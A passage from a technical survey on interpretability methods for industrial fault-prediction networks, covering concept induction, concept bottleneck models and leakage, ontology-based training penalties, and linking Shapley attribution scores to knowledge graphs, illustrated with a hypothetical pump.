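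In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with another dataset and network. They confirmed the names of 32 of 64 units, 29 of them with a statistically significant difference. Many of these names are imprecise. The unit named "fence" responded to 99% of fence pictures but also to 78% of the others, and six units had the same name, "snowy mountain". On a smaller set of pictures held back for the statistical test, five of the 32 units fell below the 80% threshold.

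### Units and image properties in agriculture

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, used measured properties instead of object names. This brings the method closer to an industrial setting, since object names are of little use for sensor data. They studied four network designs and five image datasets of crops, weeds and flowers. Earlier work had found that such networks can often classify an image from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that contains mostly background. The researchers looked for image properties that are associated with the activations on those patches.

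A program computed several hundred numbers for each patch, covering texture, edges and shapes. The researchers divided the range of each number into equal intervals and made every interval a class in an ontology. For P101, they could divide oil temperatures from 20 to 80 °C into five intervals of 12 °C. If DL-Learner then examined a unit that responds to warm oil, it might return

```
Recording ⊓ ∃hasOilTemperature.From56To68C
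```

This would expose the shortcut without an engineer having suspected it, provided someone had included the oil temperature among the measured properties.

Dalal and colleagues ran DL-Learner on 70% of the patches and tested the expressions on the other 30%. For each expression, they compared a unit's activations on patches that fit it with those on patches that don't. They required a significant difference and an effect size, Cliff's delta, of at least 0.33. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.33 means that a random patch that fits the expression activates the unit more strongly than one that doesn't about two times in three.

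The analysis started with 105,000 combinations of a unit and a family of properties. DL-Learner found a testable expression for 48,013 of them, and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. Averaged over datasets and patch positions, the pass rate was 40.2% at middle layers, 26.9% at somewhat deeper layers and 12.0% at the deepest layers studied.

Part of this decline comes from the design of the study. A language model, Claude Sonnet, selected which families to test at which layers, and the two with the highest pass rates, edges (64.5%) and Gabor texture filters (60.9%), were tested only at middle layers. Pass rates also declined for families tested at all three depths. Tamura texture measures, for example, fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%. Depth does seem to matter, but the overall averages exaggerate its effect for some families. Deep units may also respond to things that can be named but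 that measures of edges and texture can't express.

The pass rates do not correspond to how much the networks rely on the background. On a dataset of crops and weeds, networks classified 91% of the patches correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 29.0% of the tested pairs passed. On a sugarcane dataset, networks classified 16.9% of the patches correctly, only modestly better than the 9.1% expected from guessing, yet 40.5% of the pairs passed.

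### Why a validated name does not show an effect

The test in the agricultural study compares image properties with a unit's activations. It does not use the weights connecting the unit to the output, so a unit could pass with the same result even if all those weights were zero.

To focus on relevant units, Dalal and colleagues first selected those whose activations correlated with the network's confidence in its prediction. But a unit can correlate with that confidence while having little or no effect on it. In the two-unit network for P101, u₁ responds to the 90 hertz peak with a weight of 0.08, and u₂ responds to warm oil with a weight of 2.14. Suppose the archive has 50 recordings with worn races and warm oil, where both units are at 1, and 50 with healthy races and cold oil, where both are at 0. Then u₁ and u₂ correlate equally well with the fault score, so both would pass the selection.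 DL-Learner could also describe either unit by the peak or by the temperature, because the two properties separate the examples in this archive equally well.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations do not establish which features influence the classification, and propose changing or removing those features to find out. On P101, an engineer could also set each unit to 0 in turn. The output for "bearing fault" would barely change without u₁, as when the engineer swapped the vibration, but would fall sharply without u₂, as when the engineer swapped the oil temperature.

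## Building engineering concepts into the network

Mapping networks and concept induction attach named concepts to a network after training, and those concepts may play no part in its computation. An engineer who can train a new network can instead choose the concepts first and make the output depend on them.

A concept bottleneck model builds engineering concepts into the network in two steps. A concept encoder g turns the sensor readings x into one number per concept, ĉ = g(x), and a predictor f computes the output from those numbers alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). For P101, the encoder might output 0.9 for "worn outer race" and 0.1 for "misaligned coupling". The predictor would turn these two numbers into a fault label without using the vibration or oil temperature readings directly. Koh and colleagues gave the design its present form in 2020, and most of the early work applied it to image classification.

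### Four degraded components in a jet engine

Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, were the first to apply the design to predicting remaining useful life (RUL). They used N-CMAPSS, a public dataset of simulated turbofan engines run under realistic flight conditions until failure. Each of their four concepts indicates whether a particular component is degraded: the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine or the low-pressure turbine. The concept names come from a plain list, but an engineer could link each one to an ontology class.

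The Industrial Ontologies Foundry's *degraded state* entry has no test for degradation, so a threshold provides one. The simulator has hidden parameters for the efficiency and flow of each component, and a component counts as degraded when the lower of the two falls to −0.0015 or below. A real plant has no such parameters, so Forest and colleagues suggest taking the labels from inspections after a failure.

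The encoder is a convolutional network that reads 18 signals over 500 seconds of flight. The predictor is a single linear layer, so the RUL is a weighted sum of whatever the bottleneck contains. Training adjusts both parts together to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = (true RUL − predicted RUL)² + λ · concept error

The concept error is −ln(c) if the component is degraded and −ln(1 − c) if it is healthy, where c is the predicted concept value. The weight λ, set to 0.1, determines how much correct concepts count relative to a correct RUL. The formula expresses RUL in hundreds of cycles.

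Forest and colleagues compared four versions of the bottleneck. A Boolean model rounds each concept to 0 or 1. A fuzzy model passes on the value between 0 and 1. A hybrid model adds unnamed numbers, which training can use for anything that improves the RUL estimate. A concept embedding model replaces each concept's single number with a vector v of 16 numbers, which it mixes from two others:

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

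Here p is the predicted probability that the component is degraded, v⁺ is a vector for "degraded", and v⁻ is a vector for "healthy". The encoder recomputes both vectors from each recording.

Two ordinary networks served as black-box baselines. One predicts only the RUL. The other also has a classifier that identifies the degraded components, but it does not use the classifier's output to estimate the RUL.

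| Model | Input to the last layer | RUL error, single faults | RUL error, with combined faults | Concept accuracy, single faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 256 unnamed numbers | 6.79 | 6.41 | – |
| Network with fault classifier | 256 unnamed numbers | 6.27 | 6.23 | 96.0% |
| Boolean bottleneck | 4 yes-or-no values | 12.50 | 11.20 | 95.7% |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | 4 values from 0 to 1 | 8.08 | 8.13 | 92.8% |
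| Hybrid bottleneck | 4 named values, 60 unnamed | 6.65 | 6.46 | 92.9% |
| Concept embedding | 4 vectors of 16 numbers | 6.15 | 6.37 | 96.2% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors in cycles, averaged over the test engines. In the single-fault test, the embedding model had the lowest average error, but it beat the plain network on only nine of the 16 engines. The evidence that the embedding model is at least as accurate as the plain network is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

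The concept accuracies are high partly because most components are healthy most of the time. Each component degrades in only one of the four groups of engines, so a model that always predicted "healthy" would be right about three-quarters of the time or more. The network with the separate classifier also reaches 96.0% concept accuracy, although its RUL estimate does not use the classifier's output. High concept accuracy is therefore no evidence that the RUL estimate depends on the concepts.

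In the second test, some engines had degradation in both turbines. Concept accuracy fell to between 78% and 85%, mainly because the models usually identified only the more severely damaged turbine. The embedding model's RUL error hardly changed, so an engineer would have received a good estimate of when the engine would fail but an incomplete diagnosis.

### Correcting a concept after an inspection

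A bottleneck lets a user overwrite a concept and recompute the output. Forest and colleagues designed a procedure for maintenance, where each check costs money. When a concept value rises above 0.5, an inspector examines the corresponding component. If it is degraded, the inspector sets the concept to 1 for that cycle and all later ones, since wear does not reverse without repair. The model then gives a new RUL estimate.

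They tested the procedure on the simulated engines, using the known state of each component in place of an inspector's report:

| Model | RUL error before | RUL error after |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean bottleneck | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding | 6.15 | 5.96 |

For the hybrid and embedding models, the error fell by 3–4%. A second measure, which penalises late warnings more heavily, improved by about 8%. It scores an error of e cycles as exp(e/10) − 1 if the estimate is too high and exp(e/13) − 1 if it is too low, so a 10-cycle error scores 1.72 when the engine fails earlier than estimated and 1.16 when it fails later.

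These corrections always lower the RUL estimate, because they only raise a concept to 1. Some of the gain may come from lowering estimates that were too high, regardless of what the inspector found. A fair comparison would lower the estimates by the same amount without an inspection. Under this procedure, no one inspects a component whose concept stays below 0.5, so the less damaged turbine in a combined fault would usually be missed.

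*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for these models, instead limits the number of corrections and uses them on the concepts most likely to change the prediction. For an engine, that could mean inspecting a turbine with a value of 0.45 if the predicted RUL depends heavily on that value.

Surprisingly, true information made the fuzzy model much worse. A likely cause is that the model's concept values did not represent the concepts they were named after. Forest and colleagues conclude that Boolean and fuzzy bottlenecks are unsuitable for predicting remaining useful life (RUL) when there are few concepts.

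### A concept value that doubles as a countdown

Suppose a model has one concept c, "low-pressure turbine degraded", and computes

RUL = 100 − 80c

The estimate is 52 cycles when c = 0.60 and 24 cycles when c = 0.95. The screen shows "degraded" both times because c is above 0.5 in both cases. The 28-cycle difference is an example of what researchers call concept leakage, because it comes from information that the word "degraded" doesn't convey.

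Now suppose the engine really has 52 cycles left, exactly as first estimated, and an inspector confirms the damage. Although the inspector is right, raising c from 0.60 to 1 lowers the estimate to 20 cycles, which is 32 too few.

The loss explains why training produces such values. Take the same engine, with a degraded turbine and 52 cycles left, and λ = 0.1:

| Concept value | RUL term | Weighted concept term | Total |
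|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | (0.52 − 0.24)² = 0.078 | 0.1 × 0.051 = 0.005 | 0.083 |
| 0.60 | (0.52 − 0.52)² = 0 | 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.051 | 0.051 |

Training favours 0.60, although 0.95 better answers whether the turbine is degraded. If λ were 1, the total would be 0.130 for 0.95 and 0.511 for 0.60, so training would favour 0.95. A small λ therefore makes leakage more likely.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show the same effect in a task where the label is "concept 1 or concept 2". With λ = 1, the predicted values of concept 1 already varied with the label and with concept 2. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like that of the label than that of the concept. They distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts, and define the first with mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity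 reveals about another:

I(predicted concept; output) > I(true concept; output)

In the turbine example, the predicted value can distinguish 52 cycles from 24, whereas the true label is "degraded" at both.

Leakage also occurred in the turbofan study. Forest and colleagues retrained their models on the same engines with fewer concepts, down to the fan alone. They then tested the fuzzy model on an engine whose fan stayed healthy while its low-pressure turbine wore out. The fan value rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 over the engine's life, so the predictor could use it to estimate RUL. Because the value never passed the threshold, the screen would have shown "fan healthy" throughout and the concept accuracy would have been perfect. The Boolean model could not pass on this extra information, and its RUL estimate for the engine stayed constant.

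Ordinary performance figures therefore do little to reveal this problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the output, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's concept values. If the second predicts the output better, the concept values contain information that the labels do not. For RUL, an engineer could make the same comparison with two regressions.

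### Unnamed information in hybrid and embedding models

The hybrid and embedding models kept a low RUL error even when the fan was their only concept. Forest and colleagues explain that the hybrid model stored the missing information in its unnamed numbers, and the embedding model stored it in v⁻, the vector for a healthy fan. The predicted probability that the fan was unhealthy stayed low, as it should.

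They describe both models as accurate without leakage, because the displayed fan value did not rise. But a "healthy fan" vector that tracks turbine wear is a clear case of leakage by the definition Parisini and colleagues use. The embedding model's screen would show "fan healthy, 0.02" at both 52 and 24 cycles, even though the 16 numbers behind that entry had changed. The engineer would get even less information than from the fuzzy model, where the displayed value at least changes.

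The loss requires only that the model can predict the concept from these vectors, and sixteen numbers leave ample room for other information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in synthetic experiments that the number of dimensions per concept strongly affects leakage. Embedding models were intended to remove the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but Parisini and colleagues conclude that the trade-off remains and that these models favor accuracy.

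The turbofan figures fit this view. The model with four yes-or-no values had an error of 12.50 cycles and the model with four vectors had an error of 6.15, with almost the same concept accuracy. Some of the difference may come from the difficulty of training a model that rounds its values, but much of the vector model's accuracy must come from information that isn't shown to the user as a named concept. Forest and colleagues rate the hybrid model as only partly interpretable and the embedding model as interpretable, but the second rating is hard to defend.

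### The cost of closing the leak

The obvious remedy for leakage is to pass only 0 or 1 for each concept to the predictor. Parisini and colleagues combine this with independent training, in which the predictor learns from true concept labels instead of the encoder's values. Such a model cannot leak by their definition, but it also cannot track remaining life while the concept labels stay the same. Suppose the label "degraded" applies to the last 60 cycles of an engine's life. The best single estimate for all of them is 30 cycles, with a root-mean-square error of 60/√12, or 17.3 cycles. Better training cannot reduce that error, because the predictor receives the same label throughout those 60 cycles.

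Finer concepts would reduce the error. If an inspector could distinguish slight, moderate and severe degradation, each lasting 20 cycles, a perfect encoder would bring it down to 20/√12, or 5.8 cycles. The countdown would then consist of named stages that an engineer could check. But the plant would need graded labels for its training data, and Forest and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels partly because they are easier to obtain.

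Other methods limit leakage without rounding. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a third term to the loss that penalises information in each concept's representation that is irrelevant to that concept. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) uses a finite set of formulas to compute the output from the concepts. If the input can only affect which of four formulas applies, at most two bits of unnamed information can bypass the concepts.

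That second work also gives the most practical argument against bypasses. When the inputs are noisy or unlike the training data, models that let information around the bottleneck cannot recover their accuracy even if a user corrects every concept. One of these models, LICEM, had a mean absolute error of about 100 before any corrections and still performed poorly after every concept was corrected. Models whose formulas matched the true relationship did recover. However, the experiment set the number of formulas to the true number for each dataset, which plant engineers would not know in advance.

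*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers. Its score for the integrity of a concept layer was associated with larger gains from correct interventions and larger losses from deliberately wrong ones. The losses matter too, because a model that shrugs off a false concept isn't using it much. (The same idea serves as a test of faithfulness.)

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing all leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and on a dataset of bird photographs, the models that restricted leakage lost the most accuracy when concepts were missing. The paper proposes allowing benign leakage, meaning that the model stays accurate and responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, training also minimises the output error when every concept is set to its true value.

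This is a reasonable aim for plant operators who mainly want a good estimate they can update after an inspection. It is less useful to an engineer who asks why the estimate is 24 cycles instead of 52, since the answer may still lie in the unnamed part. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts limit the explanations of any model, leaky or not. But with a strict bottleneck, missing concepts at least show up as a poor estimate.

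Even a strict bottleneck would not remove P101's shortcut. In the plant's records, worn races coincide with warm oil, so the encoder could learn to output "worn outer race" whenever the oil is warm. The fault label would still depend on the concept, but the concept would reflect oil temperature rather than wear. An inspector who found a healthy race on a hot day could at least set the concept to 0 and cancel the false alarm.

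Few industrial versions of this design exist so far. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to product images, classifying each only as normal or anomalous. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, supplies the concept labels. This saves experts' time, but the vocabulary depends on what that model can recognise, and the approach offers no obvious help with vibration signals. The small bottleneck model then runs without the vision-language model, uses little memory and is fast enough for real-time use.

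### Process knowledge in the training of an assembly-line model

Engineering knowledge can also enter a network through the loss alone, without a layer of named concepts. *NSF-MAP* (Shyalika, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this for a laboratory assembly line at the University of South Carolina, where four robots assemble and disassemble a model rocket. An anomaly is a missing part, such as the nose or a section of the body. The dataset contains 166,000 sensor records and camera images from 285 assembly cycles.

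The network combines an autoencoder for the sensor readings with an image classifier stripped of its last layer. It outputs the values of two sensors and a numeric anomaly label for the next time step, and a final layer sorts the label into anomaly types. The images contribute in only two of the cycle's 21 states, when the cameras can see the rocket.

An ontology describes the process. For each state, it records what every robot does, which anomalies can occur and which range each sensor should stay in. A potentiometer on a robot arm, for instance, has one normal range while the arm is lifting and another while it waits. During training, the loss adds a penalty in two situations:

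- the network predicts an anomaly but a predicted sensor value is within its range;
- the network predicts normal operation but a predicted sensor value is outside its range.

The formula counts violations separately for each sensor, so if one sensor is in range and the other is not, "anomaly" and "normal" each incur one penalty, and the ontology gives no reason to prefer either label. The count also stays the same when a prediction shifts slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The software would need a smoother version of the published formula for the penalty to work as described.

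Shyalika and colleagues measured each component's contribution. In two versions they froze the sensor encoder after its initial training, a form of transfer learning.

| Model | Accuracy, 80% of data for training | Accuracy, 60% for training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 63% | 53% |
| Sensors and images | 72% | 64% |
| … with frozen encoder | 88% | 78% |
| … with ontology penalty | 90% | 80% |
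| … with both | 93% | 83% |

The penalty added 18 percentage points to the basic model but only 5 when the encoder was frozen, so much of its benefit overlaps with that of a simpler change. In four of the five rows, the second column is exactly ten points below the first. Separate experiments rarely produce such a regular pattern, which is a reason for some caution about the second column.

### Which part of the explanation describes the classifier

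The ontology also generates explanations once the network is trained. In Shyalika and colleagues' example, the network predicts 3000 for a variable in state 4, for which the ontology specifies a normal range of 6000 to 8000. The system then shows the engineer which variable is responsible for the anomaly, what the robots were doing and what the normal range was.

| Statement | Where it comes from | What it describes |
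|---|---|---|
| The predicted value is 3000 | The network's output | The network |
| The normal range is 6000 to 8000 | The ontology | The process |
| The robots have this function in state 4 | The ontology | The process |
| This variable is responsible for the anomaly | A comparison of 3000 with the range | Not established |

The last statement may not be the reason for the alarm, although an engineer would read it that way. The network computes the anomaly label and the sensor values side by side from the same internal features, rather than deriving the label from a range check on the predicted values. In state 4, those features include the camera image. The image classifier alone identified anomalies with 97% accuracy, so a picture of an incomplete rocket may well have caused the alarm. If replacing that picture with one of a complete rocket made the alarm disappear, the value of 3000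 would not be the reason.

The training penalty makes this harder to notice. It penalizes the network when its label disagrees with its predicted sensor values, so the explanation will usually look consistent even if the network didn't use those values to choose the label.

The ontology is more dependable as a check on the output. It records that a missing nose can occur only from state 8 onwards, so a "missing nose" label in state 4 must be wrong. Shyalika and colleagues also propose treating an anomaly label as a mistake when all the sensor values are in range. That rule is riskier because the camera may have captured a missing part that the two sensors can't detect.

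They connected the system to the line's controller and cameras for live use. By then the training data were eight months old and some sensor ranges had shifted, so they had to adjust the code. Outdated ranges would also produce wrong explanations, even if the network had not changed. They reported the accuracy of the labels, but not whether the explanations were correct or useful.

### Class hierarchies and logic inside the network

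In *Taxonomy-Informed Neural Networks for Smart Manufacturing* (2024), Terziyan and Vitko, who had earlier turned networks into SWRL rules, used the loss to bring an ontology's class hierarchy into training. This gave the networks knowledge of which classes are subclasses of others and which things belong to which class. They report that this improves the trained models, and they hope it will let networks learn from less data.

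In a simple example for P101, the network should never give "outer-race fault" a higher probability than "bearing fault", because every outer-race fault is a bearing fault. If it outputs 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the loss could add a penalty of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Unlike a count of violations, this penalty shrinks gradually as the two outputs get closer.

*TaxoKnow* (Pourvali, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of labels in a similar way to help with rare classes. A plant with five recordings of ball damage and 500 of other bearing faults could use the larger group to guide predictions for the smaller one. In both methods, the hierarchy makes the labels more coherent but does not explain why the network chose them. A network that relies on oil temperature can avoid the penalty entirely by raising both probabilities whenever the oil is warm.

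*Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, a review by Hamilton and Ali, describes three ways to build knowledge into a network. Knowledge can enter through the loss (as with these penalties), through the network's nodes, or through tensors, which are arrays of numbers that encode objects and logical relations. Tensor methods scale poorly because the arrays grow rapidly with the number of objects and relations.

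Knowledge in the nodes has the clearest value for explanation, because it stays in the computation after training. In one design that the review describes, a node computes a weighted "and" of its inputs:

output = 1 − Σ w_j (1 − x_j), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If "high vibration" is 0.9 true, "high temperature" is 0.8 true and both weights are 1, the output is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. If training reduces the temperature's weight to 0.1, the output is 0.88, and an engineer can see from the weight that temperature hardly affects the output. The inputs still need trustworthy names, because a value for "high vibration" that comes from another network could leak other information, as a concept in a bottleneck can.

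The review concludes that purely data-driven models are accurate but opaque and generalise poorly, that expert systems are transparent but less accurate, and that research is moving towards combining the two. It recommends building logic into the networks themselves and expects this to eventually produce autonomous maintenance systems that can justify their plans. There is little evidence for that expectation yet, since the review finds few applications so far. The measured benefits it cites are mainly in performance. For example, an autoencoder trained with the laws of thermodynamics on data from a real chiller plant had 77.4% fewer false positives than a standard one.

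Of the 3,495 maintenance studies the review selected, only 18 mention an ontology or a knowledge graph. A small language model classified the studies from their titles and abstracts. The true number is therefore probably higher, but ontologies remain rare in this field.

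## Linking scores and predictions to a knowledge graph

Engineers with a working network may not want to rebuild it around named concepts. They can instead use methods that add domain knowledge to its results without changing the network. Software first computes an attribution score for each input feature, which measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction. A knowledge graph then links the features to sensors, parts and maintenance records, and a template or a language model turns this information into a sentence. P101's screen might show "Bearing fault, mainly because of vibration at B2, last greased in March."

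That sentence depends on three links, each of which can fail independently: the scores must reflect what the network computes, the graph must attach them to the right things, and the sentence must report them correctly.

### From the network to a score

The most common scores are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the usual method for computing them, treats the input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe a feature's score as its contribution to the prediction, averaged over all possible combinations of features. As a formula:

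φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from a set of reference recordings. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. This amounts to switching the features to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature i is switched.

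Suppose the plant replaces P101's network with one trained on recordings from all seasons. The new network's four input features are the vibration energy in the bearing's frequency band, the kurtosis of the vibration (a measure of how spiky it is), the motor current and the oil temperature.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Base: average output for "bearing fault" on the reference recordings | 0.10 |
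| Bearing-band energy | +0.35 |
| Kurtosis | +0.15 |
| Motor current | −0.05 |
| Oil temperature | +0.05 |
| Today's output | 0.60 |

The first two scores can be calculated from four outputs if the current and the temperature each shift the output by the same amount in every combination of features. The base output is 0.10. Today's bearing-band energy alone raises it to 0.35, today's kurtosis alone raises it to 0.15, and both together raise it to 0.60. The energy adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, which averages 0.35. Kurtosis adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, which averages 0.15. An engineer who reads +0.15 as the effect of kurtosis alone would overestimate that effect threefold, because the score includes half of the extra effect that the two features have together.

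Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value, a property called local accuracy. *NEURON* (2026), a clinical study, checked this for its own model and found a gap of 0.000 between the two. Local accuracy doesn't guarantee that the scores divide the difference in a useful way.

The same calculation could have exposed the shortcut in P101's earlier network, which relied on oil temperature. If all the vibration readings count as one feature and the oil temperature as another, the scores are as follows:

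| Reference recordings | Base | Vibration | Oil temperature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pumps in winter | 0.14 | +0.01 | +0.45 | 0.60 |
| Healthy pumps with equally warm oil | 0.58 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The problem is obvious with the winter recordings as the reference but not with the warm ones, because replacing one temperature with an equal one changes nothing, and nearly the whole output ends up in the base. Equally warm oil was the right choice for a concept activation vector, but here the engineer wants to know about every input, so the reference recordings have to vary in all of them.

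Software can compute the scores exactly only for a few features or for special kinds of model. Four features have 16 combinations, but 20,001 readings have 2²⁰⁰⁰¹. Software therefore samples the combinations or uses the structure of the model, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees. Sampling makes the scores vary between runs. *NEURON* compared 30 resampled sets of scores with a fixed set and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical proportions. That is close, but two features with similar scores could still swap places in the ranking. Checking whether such scores capture the network's computation requires separate tests.

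### From scores to parts

The graph can link each feature to the part that its sensor measures:

```
measuredOn(BearingBandEnergy, B2)
measuredOn(Kurtosis, B2)
measuredOn(MotorCurrent, M1)
measuredOn(OilTemperature, L1)
```

M1 is the motor and L1 is the lubrication system. Adding up the Shapley values for each component gives +0.50 for bearing B2, −0.05 for the motor and +0.05 for the lubrication system. All three are parts of P101, whose total of +0.50 equals the difference between today's output and the base value.

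The graph records only where the sensor is mounted, so the sums may not identify which of P101's four bearings is at fault. Vibration travels through the shaft and the housing, so damage in a neighbouring bearing could raise the same two features. The sums also depend on modelling choices. If the graph assigned the oil temperature to B2, because the oil lubricates that bearing, B2's total would be +0.55.

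Gronewald, Emrich and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining*, call this step "lifting". They study the recovery of materials from buildings before demolition, where an auditor has to document every decision. They allow scores to be added up along part-whole relations but not along class hierarchies.

A class hierarchy describes the same thing at several levels of detail. Suppose B2 is a ball bearing, every ball bearing is a bearing, and every bearing is a rotating part. Giving each of these three classes a score of +0.50 would produce a total of 1.50, although there is only 0.50 to explain. A score of +0.50 for a bearing also doesn't imply +0.50 for a worn bearing, because we would need separate evidence that B2 is worn.

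Summing scores over parts can also count some of them twice. The coupling joins the motor to the pump, so if the graph lists it as part of both, adding the motor's total to the pump's will include its score twice. Many ontologies also treat hasPart as transitive, so a part of a part is also a part of the whole. If the graph stores subtotals as well as the original scores, a query that adds up everything below P101 will count some scores again.

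Opposite signs are harder to notice because the scores cancel when added. In another recording, the bearing-band energy might score +0.30 and kurtosis −0.28. B2's total would be +0.02, which suggests that the bearing hardly mattered, although its two features had the largest effects of all. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair from a real network that classified milling-tool wear from vibration features over seven successive cuts. For one cut, the average vibration scored −3.71 along the z axis and +3.52 along the x axis. A graph that assigned both scores to the tool would show a total of −0.19.

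These are ablation scores, not Shapley values. Each is the change in the raw score for the predicted class when a feature keeps its actual value instead of the training average, so the scores may not add up to the output. For both kinds of score, the graph should keep the positive and negative totals separate. Even then, an engineer shouldn't conclude that two physical effects are competing in the tool. Chen and colleagues warn that correlated features can get opposite signs without having opposite physical effects.

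Chen and colleagues also give an example of a feature that a graph would probably mislabel, the average of an accelerometer signal. This average mainly reflects the sensor's offset and slow drift, not the strength of the vibration. Because drift accumulates with cutting time, the network may have used the averages partly to estimate how long a tool had been cutting. Its macro F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and gives every wear class equal weight, was 98.4% on further cuts by the tools it had trained on, but only 55.9% on tools it had never seen. Chen and colleagues suggest that the averages may have contributed to this gap, along with wear thresholds that fall at different stages of each tool's life. A graph that linked "mean z-axis vibration" to the cutting tool would locate the sensor correctly but misrepresent what the feature measures.

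Gronewald and colleagues note that lifting works only if the graph covers the features with high scores. If nobody had linked oil temperature to the graph, the explanation of P101's earlier network would list +0.01 for vibration and omit the more important +0.45 for oil temperature. The software could prevent this by always showing the total of the unassigned scores.

### Constraints, reliability and corrections

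Gronewald and colleagues describe three more ways to combine a graph with explanations, using an old wooden door as their example. A classifier labels it a fire door with a score of 0.62, and an auditor asks why its predicted reuse value is low. An explanation method proposes changes that would raise the value, and the graph is used to check whether they are admissible. It rules out a core that isn't fire-rated, because the door belongs to a fire-compartment wall, but allows bolted hinges in place of glued ones.

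The graph also marks each statement as assumed, confirmed or deleted, and gives it a reliability score. When the auditor finds that the door's seal blocks only smoke, the system deletes the fire rating, confirms the door as a smoke-control door, and records who made the change, when and why. The correction can later serve as evidence for revising the ontology.

On P101, this record would be more useful than the sums. If a technician opened the housing and found that B2 was not worn, the system could delete "B2 is worn" from the graph and show the correction to the next engineer. The network would stay the same, however, so a similar recording would again produce an output of 0.60. Gronewald and colleagues wrote a position paper and have not yet tested whether auditors make better decisions with such a system.

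### Describing models and datasets in the graph

The graph can also hold facts about the network. Publio, Esteves and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Schema*, presented the first release of a vocabulary for this purpose, developed in a W3C community group. It has classes for datasets, features, algorithms, software settings, training runs, models and evaluations. In simplified form, the entry for P101's new network might begin:

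```
Run(training12)
hasInput(training12, recordings2026)
hasOutput(training12, network7)
Model(network7)
```

If the plant later discovers that a thermometer was faulty in May, a query can list every network trained on its readings. If someone stored the recording dates, another query could show that the healthy and faulty recordings came from different seasons, one group from winter and the other from summer. Such records, called provenance, can expose a shortcut before anyone computes a score.

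The first release of ML-Schema has no class for explanations. In *XMLPO*, Xhani, Rebelo Moreira and colleagues (2024) extended it with classes for explanation methods, their results and evaluation measures. They tested the extension at an automotive manufacturer, where four kinds of tree-based model predicted attributes of a product line. Queries to the graph returned the models' error figures and the features with the highest SHAP scores. The company's staff said that these features matched their intuition, which is evidence only that the explanations are plausible. Xhani and colleagues did not measure the quality of the explanations.

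Their paper also misinterprets the signs of the scores. It says that if a feature has a positive score, raising the feature's value raises the prediction. But the sign shows whether the feature's current value pushed the output above or below the base, not how the output would change if the value rose. For example, suppose a model's output is 2x and x averages 10 in the reference recordings. If x is 6 today, its Shapley value is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, yet raising x would raise the output. An engineer who followed the paper's interpretation could turn a setting in the wrong direction, even though the graph had stored every score correctly.

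Other schemas help check a model before it runs. *ExeKGLib* (2025) describes in a graph which machine learning tasks and methods are permitted, and its software validates a sequence of steps against these constraints.

Bosch used an ontology to make models easier to reuse. *SemML* (Zhou, Svetashova and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for monitoring welds in car bodies. The same measurement appears as Strom, CurrentAmp or CurrentCurve in different data sources, so an engineer links these names to one ontology term for welding current. A reasoner then infers that current, voltage and resistance are all curves over time, and adapts a stored machine-learning pipeline to the dataset. When new data arrive, engineers annotate the columns instead of rewriting the code.

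Fourteen Bosch experts tried the two annotation tools. They took about 50 seconds to add a term to the ontology by filling in a template, and 90% of the terms were fully correct. Most participants also mapped every column in the test files correctly. Knowledge of welding improved their results, while experience with semantic technologies made little difference, which is encouraging for plants without an ontology specialist. Users also reported needing about 8 meetings to understand a new dataset instead of 18, but this figure comes from subjective feedback rather than a controlled comparison.

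SemML's interpreter module displays models, predictions and raw data using the ontology's names. These names make charts easier to discuss because everyone can see that "Strom" means welding current, but they do not show how a model uses the current. Zhou and colleagues collected only users' opinions on this module and left a fuller evaluation for later.

### The cost of building and maintaining the graph

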